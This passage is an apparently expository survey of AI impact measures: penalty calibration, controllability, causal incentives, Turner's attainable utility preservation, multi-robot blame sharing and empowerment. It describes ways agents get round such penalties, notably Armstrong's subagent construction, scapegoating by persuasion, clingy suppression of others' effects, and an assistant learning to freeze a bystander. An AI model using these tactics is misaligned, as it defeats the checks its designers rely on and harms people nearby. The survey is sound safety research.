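The charge is the difference in risk between the action and a safe default, the least committing action that serves the same intent. If the action is sending an email, the default is saving a draft. The contract fixes the default beforehand because an operator who could choose it after seeing the charge would pick whichever default made the charge smallest. Recomputing the scope allows the same abuse.

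Chen also proves that splitting a transaction does not lower the charge within one contractual boundary, so ten payments of 100 incur the same charge as one of 1,000. Opening a new session or relabelling an action could still evade the charge unless the contract adds such cases together. These results concern accounting, and Chen does not claim that the charges make an agent's behaviour safer. If no less risky substitute exists, the agent may refuse the task.

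### Calibrating the penalty's weight

Whatever its scope, a penalty needs a weight λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works, using a more general form of AUP. They replace the Q-values with any scores q_1, …, q_N that can rate an action in a state, for instance ratings from small language models. The penalty is the total difference from a baseline action a_0:

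Δ(s, a) = Σ_i | q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a_0) |

The agent takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ_t · Δ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1 for the harm done, and the weight changes by the rule

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η · (ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. Harm above α raises the weight, and harmless steps lower it. Let λ̄ be a weight so high that the agent always takes the baseline action. Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 steps the average loss is at most

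α + ((λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

With α = 0.1, η = 0.1, λ_0 = 0 and λ̄ = 1, this gives 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.111 after 1,000. The proof holds however states arise, but requires a baseline action that never causes loss.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. These games lack a no-op, so the baseline was the option with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations that the agent could have avoided. In one game, an agent that ignored the penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and a reward of 54. With a target of 10 per cent, the agent had a violation rate of 10.9 per cent and a reward of 49. Always taking the baseline option earned 35. These figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps, with violations judged by a language model. Overman and Bayati caution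 that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

An impact penalty that replaces Q-values with arbitrary scores can penalize the agent for things it cannot influence. Exact Q-values for an exogenous goal cancel because they follow from the transition function. But a language model that rates actions may wrongly predict that an action affects the stock market, and the two ratings may then not cancel. Telling the model to ignore variables outside V could therefore remove some false alarms.

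The guarantee also shows why leaving out the wrong variable is worse than keeping one too many. To stop the agent from taking action a, λ must be at least

(U(s, a) − U(s, a_0)) / Δ(s, a)

If the action is more useful than the baseline by 5 and its penalty Δ(s, a) is 0.5, a weight of 10 is enough to offset that advantage. If the action's only side effect is on a variable that the designer has wrongly excluded, the penalty can be zero, and then no weight will stop the agent, however often it causes harm. Overman and Bayati's proof rules this out by assuming that every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty.

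## What an agent could change and what it did change

A list of the variables a robot can influence does not show which of them it changed on a particular occasion, or whether changing them helped it do its job. Suppose the robot opens the hallway door to fetch a cup from the kitchen, and wind from the open door knocks over the vase. On the way, the robot passes a lamp that it could have switched off but leaves on.

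| Variable | Can the robot influence it? | Did it? | Does it have an incentive to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | No | No | No |
| Lamp | Yes | No | No |
| Vase | Yes | Yes | No |
| Door | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent can also have an incentive to influence a variable that it leaves unchanged. If the door is already open, the robot needs it to stay open and just has to leave it that way.

### The idle agent and the box

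The second column of the table is the hardest to define. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021), in *Did I Do That?*, needed a definition because they wanted to reward learning agents for finding new things to control. They start with the perceived effect of an action, e(a) = o′ − o, which is the next observation minus the present one. An effect is controllable if some other action would have produced a different one:

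e(ã) ≠ e(a) for at least one action ã

An agent stands next to a box and does nothing. The box stays where it is, but it would have moved if the agent had stepped left. By this definition, the idle agent controls the box, and an agent rewarded for controllable effects would earn reward for almost any action in any state.

Corcoll and colleagues reject comparing each action with the no-op, although this seems to solve the problem with the box, which also stays put under the no-op. In their counterexample, a bomb is about to explode next to the agent. The agent will lose health if it stands still or moves left, and will be safe if it moves right. Compared with the no-op, standing still has no effect, so the agent gets no blame for an injury it could easily have avoided.

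Their alternative draws on the way people assign causes. When lightning sets fire to a forest, people name the lightning as the cause and not the oxygen, because oxygen is normally there. The controlled effect of an action is therefore its perceived effect minus the normal one, and they take the normal effect to be the average over all the actions the agent could have taken:

c(a) = e(a) − average of e(ã) over all actions ã

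The explosion itself looks the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels out.

### What counts as normal

If the agent has three actions and loses 1 unit of health to the bomb when it stands still or moves left, the average effect is −2/3. Under this formula, standing still is therefore blamed for a loss of 1/3 of a unit, and moving right gets credit for saving 2/3 of a unit. Corcoll and colleagues instead say that the formula treats an unchanged health bar as normal. The agent would then be to blame for the injury if it stood still or moved left, and moving right would count only as a change of position.

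| What counts as normal | Move left | Stand still | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of the no-op | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The average over all actions | −1/3 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| No loss of health | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The verdict they describe is in the last row. To get it, a designer has to declare that losing no health is normal.

In every row, moving right scores 1 more than standing still. If a designer adds these signed numbers to the reward, the definition of normal does not affect which action is best. Some impact penalties, such as attainable utility preservation, take absolute values instead. In the first two rows, the penalty is then largest for escaping the bomb, and the agent has a reason to step away only in the last row.

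Using the average as the normal effect also leaves the idle agent with some responsibility. If one of its five actions would push the box one square, the normal effect is 1/5 of a square, so the idle agent is responsible for −1/5 of a square of movement even though the box did not move. Corcoll and colleagues apply a threshold in their experiments, which can remove small values like this one. But if four of the five actions would push the box one square, the value is −4/5.

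Blame also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the only two actions are breaking a vase and leaving it alone, an agent that breaks the vase gets blame for half a vase. If the designer lists nine ways of breaking it and one of leaving it alone, the agent gets blame for a tenth of a vase, whichever way it breaks it.

The formula gives every action equal weight. Weighting the actions by how often the agent takes them would be worse, because a robot that breaks the vase 99 times out of 100 would get only a hundredth of the blame each time. However, a network that estimates the formula's result from an agent's experience may give more weight to the actions the agent takes most often. Corcoll and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate needs varied data, ideally from an agent that acts at random. They also call their measure of normality far from ideal and think a system should learn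 what is normal in each context.

### A network that separates controlled effects

Corcoll and colleagues trained a neural network to make this split from images. One branch sees only the current image and predicts the normal effect, ê_n. The other also sees the action and predicts the controlled effect, ê_c. Training minimises

(ê_c + ê_n − e)² + α(ê_n − e)²

averaged over the pixels and the data, where e is the change that actually followed. The first term makes the two predictions add up to that change. The second, with weight α, pushes the normal branch to explain as much as it can alone. Since this branch does not see the action, the best it can do is predict the average change, which leaves the controlled branch with whatever depends on the action.

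The team compared the network with the Attentive Dynamics Model, a 2019 method that predicts which action the agent took from two consecutive images. It treats the parts of the image it relies on for this prediction as the parts the agent controls. In a game with one agent and one randomly moving spider, it predicted the action with 88 per cent accuracy but could not mark the pixels that the agent controlled. Corcoll and colleagues suspect that this failure comes from its attention mechanism, which selects only a few patches of the image. More generally, any method based on predicting actions may miss some of what the agent controls. When an agent pushes a box, for example, its own movement reveals the action, so a model can predict it correctly without using the box.

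The team's new network did better on both objects and the agent's body. The team hid every pixel that a method had not marked, trained classifiers to detect changes from the remaining pixels, and scored the classifiers from 0 to 1. For lights that the agent switched on from a distance, the classifiers scored 0.93 with the new network and 0.41 with the older method. For boxes, they scored 0.78 and 0.32, though the new network's score varied widely between runs.

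These were small games, and the network looked only one step ahead, so it would miss a vase that falls some time after the door opens. *Motivating Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control their Environment* (Mohamed, 2021) also used the network to encourage control, which is the reverse of an impact penalty. Agents rewarded this way reached a top score of 5 in the box-pushing game, compared with 1 for agents that relied on action prediction.

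### Doing nothing as the reference

Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, return to the no-op. They borrow the word "reafference" from biology, where it means the part of a sensation that an animal causes by its own movement. A hand on a branch may feel the same shaking whether the person shakes the branch or the wind does, and only the first is reafference. They define the self-caused effect of action a, given the observation x, as

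r(a | x) = E[x′ | x, a] − E[x′ | x, no-op]

One network predicts the outcome of every action, including the no-op. Its prediction for the no-op gives the external effect, and the agent's action accounts for the rest of the change.

They answer the bomb objection, which Corcoll and Vicente had already raised in 2020, by calling it a "conceptual oversight". A loss of health may well follow when an agent does nothing, but in their view the environment causes that loss, so by definition an agent that does nothing never causes anything.

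The method worked in three simulated environments. With a pole balanced on a cart, the network separated the pull of gravity from the agent's pushes. In a game where a chicken crosses a road, it separated the chicken's movement from the cars'. In the third environment, the agent stood on a rotating platform. When the two turned in opposite directions, the view hardly changed, but the network still recovered both rotations. An impact measure also needs to separate the agent's effect from the environment's when the two cancel out, because a robot that holds a cart still against the wind has changed the outcome even though the cart has not moved.

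The two teams agree about what happens after each action and disagree only about which reference to compare it with. The no-op is a sensible reference for an agent trying to keep its balance, because the agent needs to know what its own movements add. Comparing with the no-op doesn't determine whether the agent should have moved.

### Harm the agent could have prevented

If the robot by the hallway door does nothing on a windy day, there is a 0.04 chance that the wind opens the door and breaks the vase. Doing nothing adds this risk if the baseline is holding the door shut, but adds no risk if the baseline is the no-op.

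Taking the best available action as the reference would make the robot responsible for every harm it could have prevented. A robot sent to fetch a cup would be responsible for not watering each plant it passed, and an agent with internet access would be responsible for far more. Corcoll and colleagues want to blame the agent only when it could have avoided the bomb "easily", but their formula has no term for how easy an action is. A designer could add one, for instance by counting an omission only if preventing the harm would have reduced the agent's reward by less than a fixed amount.

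That rule would give the wrong result in the sushi restaurant, where the agent can keep the dish from the customer without giving anything up. If the agent is responsible for changes it could easily have prevented, it is responsible for the eaten sushi and has a reason to take the dish. The transition function has the same structure for the sushi and the vase, since in each case something changes if the agent does nothing, and another action would prevent it. The cases differ because people want the customer to eat the sushi but do not want the vase to break.

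An omission can therefore count as the agent's only if someone has specified what the agent should do. A caretaker robot's normal action on a windy day might be to shut the door, so leaving it open would count against the robot. If the robot only fetches cups, its normal action might be to walk past. The designer would choose this reference action to suit the robot's job, much as a less invasive treatment can serve as the reference for surgery. Controllability still limits responsibility, because the robot cannot be responsible for a variable that none of its actions affects, whichever reference the designer chooses.

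### When two causes are needed

Even with an agreed reference, it may be impossible to divide a change between the robot and the wind. In the linear system, the robot's and the wind's effects on the cart simply add up. Now suppose that the vase falls exactly when the door is open and the wind is blowing. Write d = 1 if the robot has opened the door, w = 1 if there is wind, and f(d, w) = 1 if the vase breaks. A split into one part for the door and another for the wind exists only if

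f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 0

For the vase, the left-hand side is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so there is no such split. The vase would have survived without either the robot's open door or the wind, so the robot and the wind each have an effect of one broken vase. These effects add up to two broken vases, but only one vase broke.

The opposite happens when either cause is enough. Suppose the vase stands on a ledge, and the robot shoves it just as a strong gust hits it. Either the shove or the gust alone would have made the vase fall. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, and a comparison with the no-op does not attribute the fall to the robot.

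Wilkins and Stathis rule out this problem by assuming a condition they call parallel trends, under which the external effect is the same whatever the agent does. Their own example has a joint cause, though, because the agent moves forward only if it tries to and the space ahead is free. Trying to move has an effect of 1 if the space is free and 0 if it is blocked. Their formula attributes the whole movement to the agent and none of it to the free space, which seems reasonable, since people would not usually call an empty space a cause. In the hallway, the same formula makes the robot responsible for the whole vase on a windy day and for nothing on a calm one.

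An impact penalty does not need to divide responsibility into shares that add up to one. If the wind blows on 30 per cent of days and the robot cannot predict which, opening the door breaks 0.3 more vases on average than leaving it shut. A penalty based on that figure gives the robot the right reason to be careful, whatever share of responsibility the wind deserves. Shares matter more when somebody has to pay for the vase, or when the other cause is a second agent.

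### Incentives on a causal influence diagram

The last column of the first table depends on the agent's goal as well as the environment. A causal influence diagram shows both. Like the graph of the door, the wind and the vase, it has arrows for direct effects, but it also marks some nodes as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities the agent tries to maximise.

A simple way to define an incentive is to ask whether the agent would gain if it could set a variable to any value it liked. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign, even if it had no way of bringing that about. They count only effects that the agent's decision can produce. Let U be the total utility and X_d the value that variable X would have had under a different decision d. Then U_{X_d} is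 the utility if X took that value while the agent's real decision stayed the same. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation that can arise and some decision d for which

E[U_{X_d} | situation] ≠ E[U | situation]

*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an instrumental control incentive.

Suppose the robot in the hallway earns 1 point for bringing the cup and has opened the door to get it. If the door had stayed shut while the robot did everything else the same, the robot would have earned 0, so it has an incentive to control the door. The robot would still have earned 1 if the vase had stayed whole, so it has no incentive to control the vase.

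The arrows in a diagram are enough to tell whether it allows an instrumental control incentive on X, meaning that some choice of probabilities would produce one. It does exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision to X and on from X to a utility. Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but no arrow runs from the decision to illness, so the lecturer has no such incentive to control it.

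*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds impact incentives. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if it tends to influence that variable, whether the influence helps it gain utility or is only a side effect. The robot in the hallway, whose best policy is to open the door, has an impact incentive on the vase but no instrumental control incentive.

The wider notion is the relevant one for an impact measure. A penalty limited to variables with an instrumental control incentive would discourage the robot from opening the door, which its task requires, and would not apply to the vase.

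### Removing the incentive but not the ability

Instrumental control incentives are more useful for preventing manipulation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) discuss "delicate" parts of the state, such as a person's political beliefs, where deliberate action can easily do harm and it is hard to write a reward for the right outcome. They propose leaving the agent able to influence these parts but giving it nothing to gain from doing so.

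The designer chooses a default action ā and works out the values Z_ā that the delicate variables would take after it. The agent then picks the action a that maximises

U(a, Z_ā)

This is the utility that a would bring if the delicate variables behaved as they would under the default. Farquhar and colleagues call it a path-specific objective because it counts only effects that reach the utility along paths that avoid the delicate variables.

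In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. Under the new objective, the designer evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the designer updates the person's position before the agent's next decision.

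The choice of default raises the same issues as the choice of baseline for an impact measure. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or freezing them at their present values. They treat a proposal from *Agent Incentives* as a case of freezing. In that proposal, a recommender system's reward comes from a fixed model of what users prefer, so the system has nothing to gain by changing their preferences. For effects that take more than one step, the designer cannot determine the value of a path-specific objective from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions.

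### The stability assumption

A path-specific objective does not penalise side effects. Suppose the person stands beside the path, and an agent that runs past will knock them into the river. Running saves time whether or not the person falls in, so the objective favours running, whereas an impact penalty would count the fall.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influences from many directions. One example of harm is enough to show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable.

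The vase in the hallway is not stable in this sense, because the robot broke it without ever having an instrumental control incentive over it. Declaring the vase delicate would not change the robot's behavior.

The team also tested their method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where user preferences were the delicate state. The new objective slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

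## Responsibility when other agents act in the same environment

People react to what a robot does, so the robot influences their behaviour. In the diagram for finding influenceable variables, arrows run from the robot's action to what its owner sees, then to what the owner does, and then to everything the owner's actions affect. A measure that counts every influenceable variable therefore includes the owner's actions as well as the robot's.

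If an impact measure counts the effects of people's actions, the agent has a reason to restrain those people. Suppose a designer asks an AI to develop a cure for cancer with as few side effects as possible, and the baseline is the world where it does nothing. If the AI publishes the cure, many patients who would have died recover, and the measure records each recovery as a change. The AI gets a lower penalty by keeping the cure secret. Alexander Turner, lead author of *Conservative Agency*, calls an agent clingy if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own, as the agent did when it took the sushi from the customer.

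Leaving people's actions out of the measure creates the opposite problem, known as scapegoating. An agent can persuade or force a person to break a vase in its way, and the penalty stays at zero.

### Turner's counterfactuals

In 2018, Turner looked for a comparison that would avoid clinginess. He treated the agent and the person as players who each choose an action every turn. He assumed that the agent knows which parts of its environment are players and can predict them perfectly.

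If the agent makes a single decision and then stops, comparing the outcome with inaction is enough to determine what the agent is responsible for. In Turner's example, the agent faces a panel with two buttons, one of which destroys a city for a tiny gain. The city survives if the agent does nothing, so its destruction counts against the agent.

Repeated play is harder because the person can respond. Suppose a robot starts a noisy machine every evening, and a neighbour responds by cutting the building's power. In a world where the robot did nothing, the neighbour would have left the power on, so the simple comparison makes the robot responsible for the power cut. Turner's remedy is to let the person in the comparison world act as if they had seen the agent carry out its plan:

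effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H | π_M, no-op)

Here π_M is the machine's plan, π_H is the person's, and π_H | π_M is what the person would do after observing π_M. The neighbour now cuts the power in both worlds, so the power cut cancels out and only the noise remains.

This works only if the agent's earlier actions don't change what the person is able to do. Suppose the robot slides a vase along a table into a person's reach, and the person smashes it. In the comparison world the vase never moved, so the person's swing hits nothing and the vase survives, which makes the robot responsible again for the person's decision.

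For the general case, Turner therefore checked the plan one step at a time. At each step, the agent finds the effects that occur only if it takes that step instead of stopping. It is penalized for such an effect only if the same effect occurs at the same moment when it carries out the whole plan. Without this condition, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it would be penalized for a breakage that never happens, because stopping after the push would have let the vase fall. When the person swings at the vase on the table, the robot has already moved the vase in both simulations, so it breaks in both and the robot is not penalized.

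The penalty for the earlier step, when the robot slid the vase, depends on whether the simulation includes the person's later reaction. If it does, the robot is penalized in advance for the smashed vase, so it has a reason to leave the vase out of reach. One commenter called this "ex ante clinginess". Once the robot has moved the vase, however, it has no further reason to hold the person back. If the simulation leaves out the reaction, the robot is not penalized for what the person does, and it can use people as scapegoats.

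Turner concluded that any such measure has one of two faults. It either makes the agent responsible for people's reactions or assumes that the agent can't corrupt people. He knew of no value-free way to distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from taking an action after which someone happens to decide to break it. The difference can be gradual. For example, a person might cause a forest fire by lighting it, persuading someone else to light it, inciting someone without meaning to, or setting off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. Turner saw no clear difference in responsibility between these cases if the person could foresee the result.

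Commenters questioned whether penalizing an agent for people's reactions must lead it to restrain people. Restraining people is itself a large change, so the penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid influencing them. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without creating a strong incentive for offsetting. Another suggestion was to apply his formula to everything in the environment that reacts, human or not. That would remove the need to identify people, but it would also excuse the agent for anything it caused through a guard dog or a trading program.

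Turner also pointed out a problem with the inaction baseline. If an AI does nothing, its developers will probably conclude that the design has failed and build another. The baseline then contains the effects of a different AI.

### Ability in place of effects

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner decides that he had been asking the wrong question. He attributes the difficulty to thinking about "effects on the world" and instead defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip has little impact because the maker can still do almost anything else afterwards, while turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact because it uses up the resources that other goals would need. Turner writes that impact "isn't about a list of variables", which conflicts with any attempt to set a scope.

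Ideally, the measure would track people's ability to achieve their goals. Turner considered that too complicated to formalise, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the agent's own ability as a proxy, which he thought also led to better behaviour. If an agent persuades an owner to hand over a factory, it can achieve many more goals than before, and AUP penalises the gain regardless of whose decision it was. But AUP doesn't penalise the agent for persuading someone to break a vase unless one of the agent's auxiliary goals depends on the vase.

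Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a way for an agent to get around impact measures that are based on its own ability. The dispute about responsibility came up again in the comments. One commenter gave the example of a child who walks around and breaks a vase. Whether the child or his parents are responsible depends on many things, including his age, and the commenter expected that a robust impact measure would need to include such details. Turner replied that responsibility was "a red herring in impact measurement" and that simple measures already worked in complex environments.

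### Building a helper

Armstrong's agent operates in a gridworld with two buttons. It earns its task reward when any robot first steps on the blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto the red button, so the penalty depends on how soon the agent could do that. The agent can also build a second robot, called a subagent, from nearby parts.

Under stepwise inaction, the penalty is zero whenever the agent takes the no-op, so the agent can incur a penalty only while building the helper. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. During those two turns, the agent could still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its measured ability doesn't change. The agent then takes the no-op forever, while the helper acts without restriction. Adding no-op rollouts restricts the helper somewhat, because the agent does nothing in both the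 simulated future and the real one, and the helper cannot tell them apart.

Inaction from the start is a stricter baseline. Suppose the agent begins eight turns from the red button and each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The red button is then worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43, to the agent at the start. A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where that value would rise to 0.9. An agent penalized for gains in ability would receive a penalty of 0.47 there, so it takes a long detour. If it stays where it is and sends a helper down the corridor, it is still eight turns from the red button and receives no penalty.

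This works only if the agent gives up control of the helper. If the agent could shout "go south" and the helper would obey, the agent could have the red button pressed within one turn, and its measured ability would rise. The helper also must not press the red button on its own, because the agent could then collect the auxiliary reward by waiting. The penalty was meant to keep the agent from gaining the ability to press the button, but it now only keeps the helper from pressing it.

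One fix is to include the helper's abilities in the measure, but Armstrong objects that a designer would first have to define what counts as a helper. The agent could roll a boulder down the corridor instead, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the red button.

Penalties for losing an ability are harder to evade. Suppose the agent has to give its only pair of legs to the helper. If the helper is independent, the agent can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty only by making sure the helper keeps following its orders.

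| Changes in ability that the measure penalises | What the helper must do | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Ignore orders to press the red button | The agent escapes the limit |
| Losses | Obey, if the agent has given up its own means | The limit holds |
| Both | Obey, but take as long as the agent would have taken at the start | The agent can often satisfy both conditions |

AUP penalises both gains and losses. Armstrong compares the case in the last row to a man who must keep little cash in his pocket without losing the ability to get more, so he spends his cash and carries a bank card. Armstrong concludes that helpers mostly defeat AUP's aim of limiting an agent's power but leave relative reachability largely intact, because it counts only losses.

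The same trick works without a helper. If the agent blocks itself from turning while it walks, it can take the short corridor, because it can no longer turn towards the red button. The robot that locked a door and dropped the key down a drain used the same method. Armstrong worked out these constructions by hand, and no trained agent discovered them. He expects a capable agent to have far more ways of satisfying the constraints than his small robot had.

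### Tracing influence through the helper

A measure limited to influenceable variables would count what the helper does. Arrows run from the agent's action to the helper's program, then to the helper's movements, and then to the buttons. The procedure marks all three as influenceable without defining a helper, so it works equally well for the boulder.

Holding an agent responsible for its helper's effects requires a fixed scope, because a recomputed scope would drop those effects as soon as the agent gave up control of the helper. It also requires a suitable baseline. A stepwise inaction baseline without a rollout misses the helper's later actions, as it misses other delayed effects, but a baseline of inaction from the start counts them all.

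But tracing influence through the helper also makes the measure count human reactions again. Suppose a vase is safe unless the robot acts. If the robot releases a helper, the helper breaks the vase with probability 0.4. If the robot instead opens the front door, a neighbour comes in and breaks the vase with probability 0.4. The two cases have the same transition function apart from the labels, so a rule that uses only the transition function cannot hold the robot responsible for the helper's breakage but not the neighbour's. A designer who wants different answers has to specify which parts of the environment are people and which decisions are theirs to make.

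The strength of the influence separates some of the cases. If the robot can choose among 1,000 programs for the helper, each with a distinguishable result, its choice carries about 10 bits of information into the helper's behaviour. The robot has almost no influence on a neighbour who would do much the same whatever it said. An agent that could talk the neighbour into any of 1,000 different actions would also have about 10 bits of influence, and the designer would then want to count the neighbour's actions. If the robot can only release a ready-made helper or leave it switched off, its choice carries at most one bit. The same is true when an AI decides whether to publish a cure that doctors will use if they hear of it, so the strength of the influence does not separate these two cases.

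### Dividing blame among robots

In a warehouse run by one company, the designer doesn't have to protect the robots' freedom to decide, but still has to divide responsibility for what they do together. One robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor leaves room for people to pass, but several at once block the corridor. As with the open door and the wind, the harm comes from the combined actions, so the robots' separate effects don't add up to the total.

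The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, divides an outcome among its causes in shares that add up to the whole. Each cause's share is the change it makes to the outcome when it is added to the causes already present, averaged over all possible orders of adding them. If the vase breaks only when the door is open and the wind is blowing, whichever is added second gets full responsibility, so each gets half on average. If either a shove or a gust would have been enough, whichever is added first gets full responsibility, and each again gets half on average. Turner guessed in 2018 that a better account of responsibility might use something like the Shapley value. However, an exact calculation for 100 robots involves about 10³⁰ combinations.

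Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, proposed a less computationally demanding method called RECON. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor that already knows which joint states are harmful then calculates a joint penalty R_N(s), and RECON divides this penalty among the robots. Each robot then plans again, giving its task priority over minimizing its share of the penalty.

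RECON compares the actual state with reachable states that differ only in features robot i can control, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The robot's raw score is

b_i(s) = ½ · ( R* + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′) )

where the minimum covers those alternative states s′ and R* is the largest possible joint penalty. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The robot's share of the penalty is its raw score divided by the sum of all the robots' scores. Features that no robot can change, such as ocean currents, don't enter the comparison.

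Suppose two robots share a corridor. The joint penalty is 2 if both carry small shelves, 6 if one shelf is large and 10 if both are. The first robot carries a large shelf and the second a small one, so the penalty is 6. The first robot could have lowered it to 2, so its raw score is ½ · (10 + 6 − 2) = 7. The second robot's only alternative would have raised it to 10, so its score is ½ · (10 + 6 − 10) = 3. Dividing the penalty in proportion to these scores gives shares of 4.2 and 1.8. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intended to assign less of the penalty to robots that are already doing their best, and the second robot does get the smaller share. But it is still assigned 30 per cent of a penalty that it could not have reduced, because every robot's score includes R*, which is 10 here.

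RECON was tested in three simulated settings. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots made soup near smelly garbage bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves through corridors that people also used. RECON reduced the joint penalty more than the other methods did, even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, it took 4 minutes in the underwater setting, 12 in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen.

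They also ran two wheeled robots on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The version of RECON in this test used machine learning to extend the penalties to states the first plans had not reached.

| Method | Share of states with side effects |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 40.3% |
| Difference reward, an older way of dividing credit | 38.9% |
| Considerate reward, which mixes the robot's own reward with care for others | 46.8% |
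| RECON with learned penalties | 10.3% |

This is a large reduction, but the experiments used only two robots and one map. The method also assumes that each robot's movements depend only on its own state and actions. Because no robot reacts to another, none can use another as a scapegoat, so the experiments do not address Turner's problem.

### Protecting people's influence

A designer could avoid judging people's reactions by using a measure that penalises an agent for reducing what people can influence, whatever they then choose to do. The measure would not penalise an AI that published a cure for the recoveries that followed, since patients who recover can do more than before. It would penalise the agent if a helper locked people in a room, even if the agent no longer controlled the helper. This is close to the version of impact that Turner thought too complicated to formalise.

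Such a measure would have to cover everyone affected. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, studied assistants that help a user while a bystander is present. The assistant doesn't know what either person wants. Its reward is an estimate of the user's empowerment, calculated as if the user acted at random. The team also tried three simpler objectives based on how many states the user can reach or how varied those states are.

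Disempower-Grid is a test suite of small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander don't compete, because each earns a separate reward for reaching a goal and both can stand on the same goal square. In the first example, the user starts behind boxes in a corner. The assistant pushes a box into a hallway, which frees the user but traps the bystander. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its reward gave it no incentive to.

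The bystander lost empowerment in all four example environments and under all four objectives. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them was less useful to the user but harmed the bystander about as much. In another environment, the assistant had no body and could freeze the bystander for four time steps. It learned to do so more and more often during training, although its reward had no term for the bystander.

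The team then generated 110 versions of the hallway layout by moving the keys and goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. These figures don't show how common the problem would be in a home or hospital, because the team designed the layouts to include a bottleneck and a user who starts out trapped.

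Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment largely removed the harm. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user earned significantly less than with an assistant that served only the user. Computing the sum also requires a model of what every bystander can do, which would be difficult to supply for a crowded ward.

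Yang and colleagues define disempowerment relative to a reference assistant, so their measure needs a baseline too. Suppose a box already blocks a bystander's way down a hallway when the assistant arrives, and an assistant that moved at random would sometimes clear it. An assistant that leaves the box alone disempowers the bystander relative to the random assistant, but not relative to one that does nothing.

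They also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over time with later actions discounted. The bystander ends up worse off if

η · δ > ε

where ε is an upper limit on everything the bystander gains from the assistant's other behaviour. The proof is mostly bookkeeping. In practice, the difficulty would be to find ε, which requires tracing all of the assistant's indirect effects on the bystander.

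Protecting people's influence would still not prevent scapegoating by persuasion. If an agent talks a person into breaking a vase, the person could still have left it alone and has as many options as before the conversation. Empowerment measures what people are able to do, so it does not fall when an agent changes only what they choose.

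## Whether the definitions survive a change of state representation

Every measure so far, whether it protects a vase or a person's options, starts from a designer's list of state variables. The same environment can be described by many such lists. One designer may record a cart's position and the wind's strength, while another records two different combinations of position and wind strength. If both lists contain the same information, a rule about what the robot is responsible for should give the same answer for both.

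### Mixing the cart with the wind

In the linear system with the robot at p, the cart at c and the wind w, replace c and w by their sum and difference:

j = c + w, k = c − w

This change is invertible, meaning that it loses no information: c is half of j + k, and w is half of j − k. The equations become

p′ = p + u

j′ = 0.5p + 1.05j − 0.05k

k′ = 0.5p + 0.15j + 0.85k

The columns of the controllability matrix are now (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1). The third is still twice the second minus the first, so the rank is still 2. Chen shows in the lecture slides *Controllability and Observability* that an invertible change of coordinates never changes the rank, because it multiplies the whole controllability matrix by an invertible matrix.

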